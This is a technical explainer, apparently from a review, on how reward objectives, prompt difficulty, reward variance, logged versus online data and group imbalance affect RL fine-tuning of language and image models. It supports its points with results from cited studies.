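Like SWiFt, GRPO standardises the rewards in each response set, dividing by their standard deviation. For a 0-or-1 reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the gradient becomes √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p). Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, for large response sets, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p. They also show that sampling until correct responses are found, then imitating them, maximises log p. The gradient of log p is p(1 − p) divided by p, or 1 − p.

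| Objective | Gradient | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.5 | Time from 2% to 50%, as a multiple of the time from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p(1 − p) | 0.0196 | 0.25 | 4.3 |
| Reward divided by its standard deviation (GRPO) | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.14 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Log success rate | 1 − p | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because changing the step size scales the whole row. The last column assumes small steps along the exact gradient. The hard prompt's gradient is about 8% of the medium prompt's under expected reward, 28% under GRPO, and nearly twice the medium prompt's under the log success rate.

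Two papers reach seemingly contradictory conclusions about GRPO's weight on very easy prompts because they define the weight differently. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the factor that multiplies the gradient of p, which is 1/√(p(1 − p)) and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Liao and colleagues include the gradient of p in the weight, and the product, √(p(1 − p)), shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

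A real network's behavior also depends on how many prompts there are at each level of difficulty. Hernandez and colleagues measured the share of GRPO's gradient that came from prompts in different success-rate bands. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, prompts with success rates below 20% accounted for 4.7% of the gradient and prompts at 90% or above accounted for 36.4%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the shares were 12.2% and 9.6%. These are totals for each band, so a share may be small partly because the band contained few prompts.

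The choice of objective affects the course of training more than its final result. Davis and Recht note that a sufficiently expressive policy reaches a 100% success rate on every prompt under any of these objectives. The same reasoning explains why rarity was harmless for a table of separate rows. They see no general reason to prefer another objective to plain expected reward. But training that starts from a very low success rate may make little progress in the time available. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on ImageNet, an image-classification dataset with a thousand classes. REINFORCE, the basic method for raising expected reward, made no meaningful progress from a low starting success rate, even with a very large number of samples per image. Directly maximising the log success rate produced steady gains.

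### When rewards barely vary

A language model chooses among a vast number of responses, and many rewards take values between 0 and 1. If each response has its own score, the gradient on that score is

probability of the response × (its reward − the prompt's mean reward).

This term is small if the policy almost never gives the response or if the response's reward is close to the mean. So if all the likely responses get about the same reward, every term is small, even if some unlikely response would get a much higher reward.

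Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any single prompt,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3),

where L is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how strongly the parameters can change the model's scores, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. As s approaches zero the expected gradient vanishes, however far the policy is from the optimum. A prompt on which every likely response earns 0.3 is as flat as one on which every likely response earns 1. As with rare prompts, an adaptive optimiser doesn't repair this.

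Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, both small models for the time. Three of the datasets had many prompts with low rewards that barely varied. Often the model had continued the input text instead of doing the task. They then trained the models online with PPO, a widely used method for raising expected reward. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its mean reward was 0.48 with PPO and 0.05 when they trained on reference answers instead. On ToTTo, which asks for descriptions of tables, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16.

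Those correlations could also have arisen because the model never happened to sample a good response. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classifiers with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained each classifier to spread its predictions over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. Expected-reward training still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

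For a simplified linear model, they prove that expected-reward training needs time at least proportional to 1/s², where s is the spread, while supervised training needs time at most proportional to log(1/s). Reducing the spread tenfold therefore raises the lower bound for expected-reward training a hundredfold but adds only a constant to the upper bound for supervised training. Similarly, in the two-outcome example, going from a small p to 50% takes time roughly 1/p under expected reward and roughly log(1/p) under the log success rate.

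In their tests, a short phase of supervised training before reward training helped, while higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied outputs did not. On NarrativeQA, 40% of the usual supervised steps on 1% of the inputs was enough for later reward training to reach 96% of the reward that followed a full supervised phase. The supervised steps had made rewards vary more on many of the flat prompts.

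In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend these results to learned rewards and to larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training slow, if it gives likely responses nearly equal scores. The bound uses the variance averaged over all the training prompts, so it doesn't show that a single low-variance prompt falls behind when trained alongside higher-variance ones. The 2024 experiments address that question more directly. Both theorems also assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

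### When every sampled response fails

With eight responses to a prompt and a success rate of 2%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98^8, or 85%. Every reward then equals the mean, so GRPO gives each response a weight of zero and the prompt produces no update. At a success rate of 50%, the chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is less than 1%. For G responses and a success rate of p, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of no update as p^G + (1 − p)^G.

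These wasted sets remove much of the help that GRPO and the log success rate seemed to offer hard prompts. For sets of eight responses, Davis and Recht's formula gives GRPO an average update of about 0.05 at a 2% success rate, compared with 0.14 in the table. A method that imitates the average success in each set, and skips sets without one, follows the log success rate only approximately, and its average update at 2% is 0.15, compared with 0.98. At a 50% success rate both methods lose little, with updates of 0.46 and 0.50. Larger sets narrow the difference, but at a 2% success rate, a 90% chance of at least one success requires 114 responses.

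A model's average accuracy doesn't reveal how often a set of its answers mixes successes and failures. An average of 50% could mean that every prompt has a 50% success rate, in which case nearly every set is mixed, or that half the prompts always succeed and half always fail, in which case none is. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compares two ways of choosing worked solutions for the initial supervised phase. The model trained on more varied solutions produced both successes and failures on 54.7% of 64 mathematics prompts, against 46.9% for the other, despite a slightly lower average accuracy. The difference is five prompts, which is suggestive at best. Across the paper's wider set of experiments, though, the models that started from varied solutions also solved more problems after online training.

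Reweighting the responses doesn't help if the success rate is practically zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the starting model. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four online methods all failed on a task that the starting model never solved. Two of them estimate the value of intermediate steps, but even these got no reward with about five times as much training. All four worked when the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

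Between those extremes, progress on other prompts can help the model learn a hard one. If shared skills raise its success rate on the hard prompt from 2% to 10%, the chance that all eight responses fail drops from 85% to 43%, and at 30% it is only 6%. However, *POPE* (2026) found that as the model began to solve easy problems during online training, it became less able to solve hard ones. The paper attributes this to the interference between tasks described earlier. Its remedy is to train on the hard problems both with and without guidance from human solutions, so that the model earns some rewards with help and carries the behaviour over to solving them without it.

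### What changes with a fixed log

If a log holds eight responses to a prompt with a 2% success rate, there is an 85% chance that none succeeded. The log is fixed, so training on it would then never include a success for that prompt. Online training samples new responses each time it returns to the prompt. Even if the success rate stayed at 2%, the chance that every response would fail over fifty visits, with eight responses each, is only about 0.03%.

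A log with 400 responses to the prompt would do equally well, so the only difference so far is sample size. Online training also draws its samples from a policy that is improving. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, to shrink the error from 0.1 to 0.01, a method restricted to the starting policy's responses may need a hundred times as many samples, while an online method needs about twice as many. The proof covers comparisons between pairs of responses and a simple class of softmax policies, so it doesn't transfer directly to 0-or-1 rewards. It also requires a minimum batch size, which rises when the starting policy seldom gives good responses, so training on a hard prompt may never get past the first round.

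Larger logs don't help with responses that the logging policy never gives. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call these blind spots and prove that training with propensity weights can fail on them even with unlimited data. With rewards between 0 and 1, if some candidate policy puts 60% of its probability on missing responses, the chosen policy can be at least 0.6 worse than the best one. Capping the weights doesn't help, because it reduces noise and the problem is bias. Strictly speaking, a softmax policy has no blind spots unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling, because it gives every response some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a billion is still absent from any real log.

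*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, concludes that no algorithm can reliably improve on the logging policy where the data contain no information. A model may still improve there by extrapolating, for example by learning to draw five wolves from logged images of five dogs. Sachdeva and colleagues test methods that fill blind spots in this way, but the log can't be used to check whether the extrapolation is right. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues propose a compromise that learns from the log where possible and uses new trials only for the responses that the log lacks.

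Some of the results above also hold for logged data. Expected reward is flat because of the objective and the softmax function, wherever the data come from. In *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019) studied fixed datasets and found plateaus even when the data included the reward of every possible response. On a dataset of handwritten digits, maximising the log-likelihood of the correct answers gave a higher expected reward on the training data than maximising expected reward directly. Razin and colleagues' gradient bound also concerns the policy and the reward function, so it applies to any offline method that accurately estimates expected reward, including one with propensity weights.

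The gradient of reward-weighted fine-tuning on a two-outcome prompt is m × (1 − p), where m is the success rate in the log and p is the current one. At the start, p equals m at 0.02, so the gradient is 0.0196, the same as for online training on expected reward. As p rises to 50%, the online gradient grows to 0.25, while the reward-weighted gradient falls to 0.01 because m stays at 0.02. With equal small steps, reward-weighted fine-tuning takes about four times as long as online training to get from 2% to 50%, and about eleven times as long to get from 2% to 90%.

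That slowness comes from the same frequency-times-reward weight that affects rare groups, and a developer can remove it by dividing each prompt's rewards by m. The gradient then becomes 1 − p, as in supervised training, and the policy can learn quickly from even one recorded success. A prompt with no recorded successes still has a weight of zero, so SWiFt, like GRPO, has no update for it. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), which used offline training for a mathematics model, accordingly describes the method as limited by the best examples in its dataset and best suited to models that are already strong.

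### Difficulty that training can't cure

The hard prompts discussed so far all have a correct response that the policy could in principle learn to give. More samples, a supervised start or guidance can overcome that kind of difficulty. Other prompts have low rewards for reasons that training cannot fix. The answer key may be wrong, the question may omit information needed to answer it, or the reward may be close to random.

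Random rewards can have high variance without providing any learning signal. Suppose a faulty checker randomly passes half of the responses to a prompt, regardless of their content. The measured success rate is 50%, so the reward variance is at its maximum, and more than 99% of eight-response sets contain both passes and failures. GRPO will update the policy nearly every time, but the updates point in random directions and average to zero. The formula p(1 − p) is a useful guide to learning signal only if the reward depends on the response. *Goldilocks RL* proposes choosing training prompts with the largest √(p(1 − p)), and that rule alone would favour this prompt.

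Even mild checker noise does more damage on hard prompts than on easier ones. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. At a true success rate of 50%, 90% of rewarded responses are correct. At 2%, the checker rewards 1.8% of responses correctly and 9.8% in error, so only 16% of rewarded responses are correct. Reward-weighted fine-tuning on a log would then train the model toward a 16% success rate. Online training on expected reward would still favor correct responses on average, since they earn an average reward of 0.9 and incorrect ones earn 0.1, but the signal would be weak because most rewarded responses would be incorrect.

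Experiments agree that noise hurts most on hard problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models online with different shares of wrong labels. Accuracy fell most on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, dropping by 11.4% when all the labels were noisy. Performance was measurably worse even with 20% to 30% of the labels noisy. With half the labels noisy, several modified algorithms that might have been more robust still did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. Hard tasks may also have noisier rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the tests used to check code become less complete and less accurate as programming problems get harder, but it does not measure this.

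A low success rate doesn't show whether a task is hard or impossible. Eight failures out of eight are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 31%, and also with a task that nobody could do. More samples narrow the range but never exclude a small positive rate. A better test is to give the model part of a human solution. If it then succeeds, the task is possible and the checker can recognise a correct answer. If it still fails, someone has to inspect the prompt and the answer key. Both more sampling and guidance require new responses, which a log of failures doesn't contain. Until the developer collects them, giving the group more weight may only amplify errors in its rewards.

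## Experiments that vary how often a group appears in training

A direct test of rarity's effect would vary one prompt group's share of a fixed-size log of prompts, responses and rewards, then fine-tune the same model on each version. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a text or image model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) is similar, but it varies the ratio of good to bad responses in a fixed dataset rather than the mix of prompts.

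The closest tests use online training, so they may understate or overstate the gaps that logged data would produce. They could understate them because a small group in logged data may contain no successes at all, or overstate them because repeated sampling in online training can push a minority group further down, as in the example of terse and long answers.

### One domain with three-quarters of the prompts

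Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 4,000 prompts from four domains. IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative, Natural Questions (NQ) asks for facts, ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and the fourth domain is mathematics, which they tested with both GSM8K and the harder MATH. A response earned 1 if it matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise, and GRPO sampled four responses to each prompt. In the balanced run each domain had 1,000 prompts. In each skewed run one domain had 3,000 and the others about 333 each. The scores are percentages correct:

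| Training mixture | IMDB | GSM8K | MATH | NQ | ARC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.6 | 57.9 | 23.8 | 14.9 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| 75% mathematics | 87.8 | 59.0 | 24.4 | 14.0 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| 75% IMDB | 90.9 | 56.9 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 |
| 75% NQ | 89.4 | 56.2 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| 75% ARC | 88.8 | 55.3 | 22.5 | 14.2 | 48.3 | 45.8 |

In every column, the score is highest when the domain has 75% of the prompts and next highest in the balanced run, where it has 25%. When the domain has only about 8%, it scores lower than in the balanced run in all fifteen comparisons, by 1.1 points on average and 2.7 at most. Because the common domains also beat the balanced run on all five tests, these fifteen results are less likely to be due to a lucky balanced run.

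This is a shortfall relative to balanced training. We can't tell whether any domain scored lower than before training, because the paper reports only an average score (42.8) for the starting model. A developer who tracked the average over the training mixture would have missed the shortfall, because the run with 75% NQ scores about 1.1 points higher than the balanced run when the test scores are weighted by training shares.

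The shortfall was also about the same in easy and hard domains. The model gets about 90% of IMDB right and 15% of NQ, and both fell short by 0.9 points on average when they were rare in training.

Total data was constant, but a rare domain had a third as many prompts as in the balanced run. Its results could therefore be worse because it had less weight in the updates or because the model had fewer different prompts to learn from. Repeating the 333 prompts three times would have separated the two causes. The paper mentions no repeat runs, and GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so sampling error alone is over a percentage point. Most of the individual differences could be chance, and the evidence is their consistent order.

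Zhou and colleagues ran the skewed mixtures on five other models, without a balanced run, so for these we can only compare a domain at 75% with the same domain at 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 14 billion parameters but uses 2.7 billion at a time, scored higher on all five tests when the tested domain was the common one, by 0.3 to 7.7 points. Other models were less consistent. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50.3% on IMDB, about chance, after training on 3,000 film reviews, and 57.9% after training mostly on NQ.

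With Llama 3.2 1B, the average score fell from 22.3 before training to 21.8 after the run with 75% NQ, so the score on at least one test must have fallen. However, a half-point drop in a single run is weak evidence that training reduced performance in absolute terms.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the effect also depended strongly on the length of training. Zhou and colleagues repeated the model's runs with 2,000 prompts instead of 4,000, which halved the number of updates. In the IMDB-heavy runs, where mathematics made up 8% of the prompts, GSM8K accuracy was 12% after the short run and 41% after the long one. When mathematics made up 75%, accuracy was 53% and 59%. Doubling the training therefore cut the gap between common and rare from 41 points to 18. This fits the theory for a table of separate rows, in which a rare group improves slowly but keeps catching up.

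### What reweighting contributed

The paper's method, DISCO, multiplies each reward by two weights. One is log(1 + 1/w), where w is the domain's share of the prompts. This weight is 0.85 for a domain with 75% of the prompts and 2.57 for one with 8%, so each prompt from the rare domain counts three times as much. The common domain has nine times as many prompts, so it still has three times the total influence. Weighting by 1/w would make the totals equal, but it gave a lower average than the logarithm on all three models that Zhou and colleagues tried, by margins that ranged from slight to clear. The logarithmic and 1/w weights both stay fixed during training, unlike those of group DRO.

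The other weight divides each reward by the average reward in the response set, so difficult prompts count for more. DISCO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The resulting update is roughly the gradient of the log success rate, though there is still no update when all four responses fail.

Zhou and colleagues tested the weights separately on three models. These are average scores over the five tests and the four skewed mixtures:

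| Model | Plain GRPO | Domain weight only | Difficulty weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.2 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.0 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.3 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 27.9 |

The domain weight alone did little to improve the average. This is only weak evidence that a rare domain's small weight isn't to blame, because the average includes the common domain, where declines may have offset gains in other domains. On Llama, the difficulty weight alone did as well as both weights together. The combination clearly beat either weight alone only on the 0.5B model.

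Most of that model's gain has little to do with rarity. About three-quarters of it comes from MATH, where accuracy rose from about 23% to 30% in all four runs, including the one where most prompts were mathematics. The model's MATH scores are all near either 24% or 30%, and a variant of GRPO with no domain weights showed the same rise in two of its four runs. Perhaps the model switched to an answer format that the checker accepts. Without MATH, DISCO still raised scores on the rare domains by 0.8 points on average, closing about two-thirds of their shortfall. IMDB, NQ and ARC each lost between 0.3 and 1.3 points in the runs where they were common.

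The largest gains were on Qwen3-0.6B, whose average rose from 36.5 to 40.9. In the run with 75% NQ, IMDB accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.6% and MATH from 22.3% to 35.7%. However, when mathematics was the common domain, GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.9% to 55.2%. The paper doesn't test the two weights separately on this model, so we can't say which helped.

### Removing a group from an image model's training

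For images, the available evidence comes from leaving out a prompt group. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) describes a text-to-image model with 3.8 billion parameters. After pre-training, the developers trained it online on 8,406 prompts in ten categories, such as people, food and text (pictures that must contain particular words). GPT-4.1-mini scored each image against a checklist written for its prompt. The developers then repeated the 180-step training from the same starting model without the text-related prompts.

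Leaving out the text prompts lowered the average score on CVTG, a benchmark that asks for several pieces of text in one picture, from 0.869 to 0.832. A CVTG measure of how closely the drawn text matches the requested text fell from 0.951 to 0.928, and the text score on OneIG, a broader benchmark, fell from 0.960 to 0.946. These drops are relative to a run that used all the prompts, not one that used equal shares of each category. Without a text-rendering score from before this stage, we can't tell whether the model got worse at drawing text during it. The model had already learned to draw text in pre-training, and even without text prompts in this stage it did about as well on CVTG as Qwen-Image (0.829), a model five times its size.

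The number of different prompts varied while the amount of training stayed constant. Each step used 48 prompts, so 180 steps covered the full set about once and the reduced set more than once. When the developers kept only a quarter of the prompts, the score on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.930 to 0.916. Reduced variety may also explain some of the text shortfall, although the text shortfall of 0.037 and the GenEval drop of 0.014 are on different benchmarks and aren't directly comparable.

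*Lens* uses one model and reports a single run for each set. Its results are evidence that omitting a group can leave that group worse off than including it, but they can't show how much worse off a group would become as its share fell from, say, 10% to 1%.

### Changing a language's share

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) did far more runs for *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on mathematical and logical puzzles that a program can generate and check in many languages. Every run had the same total number of prompts, with 500 steps of 64 prompts each. Some runs used a single language, and one run per model drew evenly from eleven, so a language made up 100%, 9% or none of a run's prompts. The table gives gains in accuracy over the starting models, in percentage points, averaged over all nine.

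| Language tested | Trained only in that language | Even mix of eleven | Trained only in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| French | 25.6 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 20.7 | 17.3 |

Average scores on these puzzles rose in every language, with the smallest gain, 17.3 points, in Swahili. But compared with training on the even mix, training only in English left scores 3.4 points lower in Swahili and 3.7 points lower in Telugu, while English scores were 2.1 points higher.

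Swahili also gained less than English, by 8.6 points when all the prompts were in English and by 3.1 points when the languages had equal shares. Each language had 9% of the prompts in the even mix, but English kept 92% of the gain it made when it was the only training language, while Swahili kept only 64%. This is probably because English benefits more from training in the other languages.

Each run used one random seed, but the averages cover nine models from three families, and Dobler and colleagues report the same trends in each model. This makes the results the best evidence here for a general effect, though they cover only puzzles with checkable answers and fairly small models. The program also made a task harder once a model solved more than 70% of recent attempts, so models that learned faster trained on harder puzzles. The runs rewarded reasoning in English whatever the language of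 the prompt, so a model could improve on Swahili questions without getting better at reasoning in Swahili.

The study also doesn't test the range of shares found in most real logs, where a language may have 1% or 3% of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues' split of 75% to 8% is closer to a chatbot log, but many logs are more imbalanced. *Vero* (2026), which varies the weights of task categories in training on visual reasoning, keeps the ratio between the largest and smallest weight to 1.6 so that no category gets too little training.

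### When a common group helps a rare one

A group's share of the training data can be a poor guide to how much it will improve. Training only in English gave Swahili more than half the gain that training in Swahili did, and gave French 85% of the gain that training in French did. Training only in Spanish brought French within a point of its result from training in French. Korean gained 26.6 points from training on an even mix of eleven other languages, more than any language in the mix gained.

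Transfer can be uneven even between related languages. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools from Spanish requests, then tested whether it filled in the tool's fields in the user's language. After GRPO training, the success rate rose from 42% to 60% in French and from 39% to 56% in Italian, but only from 55% to 57% in Dutch. Measuring any shortfall from leaving these languages out of training would require a run that included them.

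Training on one subject sometimes improves performance on another and sometimes hinders it. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that adding mathematics prompts to programming prompts improved programming, while adding programming prompts to puzzles hindered progress on the puzzles. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports that reasoning-heavy domains tend to reinforce one another, whereas instruction following and agent tasks are largely independent. It also reports that, with a fixed training budget, each domain's share directly affects its result. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples from one domain at a time and found that mathematics and science were more vulnerable to interference than puzzles and logic.

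A group can improve slightly on average even if the model gets worse on some of its prompts. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on several domains, using 30 competition problems and 64 answers to each. The mixed model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3, though that split could easily be due to chance.

The clearest absolute losses appear on tasks that were missing from training. Dobler and colleagues trained models on puzzles in one language, then tested them on hard mathematics problems. Averaged over the eleven training languages, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 15.7 points in the training language and by 20.7 points in the others, though its accuracy on easy mathematics rose slightly. Training on English prompts mostly prevented the fall on hard problems, including in the other languages, while the even mix, with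 9% English, was less effective.

These losses depended heavily on the model. The version of Qwen3-4B that had only been pre-trained gained 14 points on the same hard problems. Training the other Qwen3 models only in Swahili or Telugu also caused severe losses on unfamiliar puzzles with English text, though results in the training language held up. Dobler and colleagues didn't use the common penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and they note that it might have reduced both the losses and the gains.

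Nearly all of this transfer happened in online training, and there is little evidence on fixed data. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) compares an online method with DPO, which learns offline from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. It reports win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that the trained model wins. On languages missing from the training data, the online method's win rate was 46.3% after training in English and 54.9% after training in five languages. DPO's win rates were 42.9% and 43.3%, so the extra languages barely helped the missing ones. DPO did benefit from more data when every language was present, with its win rate rising from 47.0% to 50.2% as the data grew from about 2,000 to 10,000 examples in each of 23 languages.

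That would put a language that is rare in the log at a disadvantage, but later results are mixed. In *CroCo* (2026), which covers seven European languages, offline DPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the separate reward model, which online training needs to score the changing policy's responses.

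Chauhan and colleagues also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct Spanish answers, which is equivalent to reward-weighted fine-tuning when every logged response has a reward of 1. The model's average score in the three missing languages was 57.9%, about the same as the 57.7% with GRPO, though its Dutch score fell by 1.9 percentage points. English mathematics, which was also absent from the training data, fell from 70.8% to 62.2% after supervised training but only to 70.4% after GRPO.

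## Experiments that compare easy and hard prompts

Image generation experiments come closest to a controlled comparison of easy and hard prompts, because researchers can build thousands of prompts from a few templates and check every picture with a program.

### How a program checks a picture

Most of these experiments use GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), the benchmark that *Lens* also uses to test its model. GenEval has templates for six types of prompt: one object, two objects, a count, a colour, a position ("a bench left of a bear") and two objects in different colours. An object detector draws a box round each object in the picture. For a count, the checker compares the number of boxes with the number in the prompt. For a position, it compares the centres of two boxes. For a colour, it cuts out the object, turns the background grey and has an image classifier choose among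 eleven colour names. A picture passes only if every element is right. The checker agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

Written text needs a different checker. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that ask for a sign with particular words, and a program that reads the words in the picture. The reward is 1 minus the number of single-character corrections the sign needs, divided by the length of the requested text. A sign with "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" earns 0.75.

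Success rates differ widely between types of prompt even before fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion v1.5 passed 97% of the time when the prompt asked for one object and 76% when it asked for a colour, but 35% for a count, 6% for two colours and 4% for a position. Position prompts are harder partly because the picture must contain both objects and also arrange them correctly. This model drew both objects in only 38% of its pictures for two-object prompts. Even when both appear, the arrangement is often wrong. IF-XL, another early model, tended to put the first-named object on the left whatever position the prompt asked for.

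Unusual combinations are also scarce in the pictures that models learn from. Ghosh and colleagues searched a huge collection of web images for the best match to each prompt. The match was right for 89% of the single-object prompts, 3% of the position prompts and none of the prompts with two colours. Prompts that ask for written text are hard because every letter has to be right. If a model drew each letter correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would write a 20-letter sign correctly only 36% of the time.

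During training, Liu and colleagues also gave partial credit for counts, positions and colours. A picture of three dogs gets 0.75 if the prompt specified four, and a picture with the right objects in the wrong places gets part of the reward. Rewards can therefore vary within a response set even when no picture is fully right, so GRPO can learn from prompts that would give no update with a pass-or-fail reward.

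### A dolphin riding a bike

Varied rewards don't help a model learn a prompt if the variation has little to do with how well the pictures match it. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the single prompt "a dolphin riding a bike". They used DDPO, which generates new pictures and trains the model to raise expected reward, and took the rewards from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. The starting model typically draws the dolphin and leaves out the bike. Training with DDPO alone failed to find pictures that contained a bike, and instead changed the style of the pictures without making them match the prompt any better. Presumably some styles scored slightly higher than others, so the gradient pushed the model toward those styles and not toward drawing a bike.

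DiffExp makes the sampled pictures more varied in two ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then multiplies the difference between them by a factor called the guidance scale. Lowering the scale makes the pictures more varied, but less faithful to the prompt and poorer in quality. DiffExp starts with a very low scale to get variety, then switches to an ordinary one to restore quality. It also picks a random word in the prompt and increases its weight by up to 20%, so if the word is "bike", a bicycle is more likely to appear.

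Once some pictures contain a bicycle, the reward can favour them. Take two hypothetical rates. If one picture in 500 had a bicycle, a batch of 64, the size that Chae and colleagues used in their main experiments, would contain at least one bicycle 12% of the time. If wider sampling raised the rate to one in 50, the figure would be 73%. In the paper's reward curves for the dolphin prompt, which plot the score against the number of pictures scored, the DiffExp curve rises well above the DDPO one.

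That experiment used only one prompt, chosen because it was known to be difficult. In a larger test, Chae and colleagues trained on 135 prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities, and DiffExp needed about 20% fewer samples to reach the same average reward. They report a similar reduction when the prompts were just animal names and the reward was for beauty, a much easier task. They also trained on 58 difficult prompts from DrawBench, another benchmark, and again got higher rewards than without DiffExp. These results show that a model can fail to improve on a hard prompt because of how it samples, even if it is able to draw the right picture. They don't show that wider sampling helps hard prompts more than easy ones.

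All of that training was online, but a developer could also use the wider sampling when collecting a log.

### When the hard prompts improve most

In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, hard prompts pulled ahead of easy ones in training, whereas they should lag if they give little signal. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model, online with an adapted form of GRPO.

| Prompt type | Share of training prompts | Score before | Score after |
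|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Colour | 6% | 81% | 92% |
| Two objects | 6% | 78% | 99% |
| Two colours | 18% | 52% | 86% |
| Count | 29% | 50% | 95% |
| Position | 41% | 24% | 99% |

Position prompts started with by far the lowest score and ended with a nearly perfect one. But Liu and colleagues had set each type's share of the training prompts according to its starting score, so the hardest type was also the most common, and the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of frequency. Counting and two-colour prompts started with almost the same score. Counting prompts, which were more common in training, gained 45 points, while two-colour prompts gained 34. This is consistent with an effect of frequency, but counting may also be easier to learn. Two-object prompts gained 21 points although they made up only 6% of the training prompts, probably because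 position and two-colour prompts also require two objects.

Some of the improvement carried over to harder requests. The training prompts asked for two to four objects, but accuracy on requests for five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%. Scores on GenEval itself have little room to improve. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a highest overall score of 0.97 among methods of this family, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO.

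The most detailed evidence on easy and hard prompts comes from a study of a different question. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) asked how many pictures the untrained model would have to draw for the best of them to match a single picture from the trained model, the public version of Flow-GRPO. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new test prompts, of which 258 were harder combinations of familiar objects and 140 used objects that the training reward couldn't recognise. Each model drew 32 pictures per prompt. A picture counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges, a detector and a vision-language model, and people checked some of the pictures for every prompt.

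Single pictures were correct 41.2% of the time before training and 68.0% after. The gains varied widely, and we need to define an equal gain to compare them.

### Log-odds and percentage points

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Suppose training multiplies the odds by six on every prompt, which adds 1.79 to the log-odds:

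| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9% | 8.9 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 85.7% | 35.7 | 1.79 |
| 90% | 98.2% | 8.2 | 1.79 |

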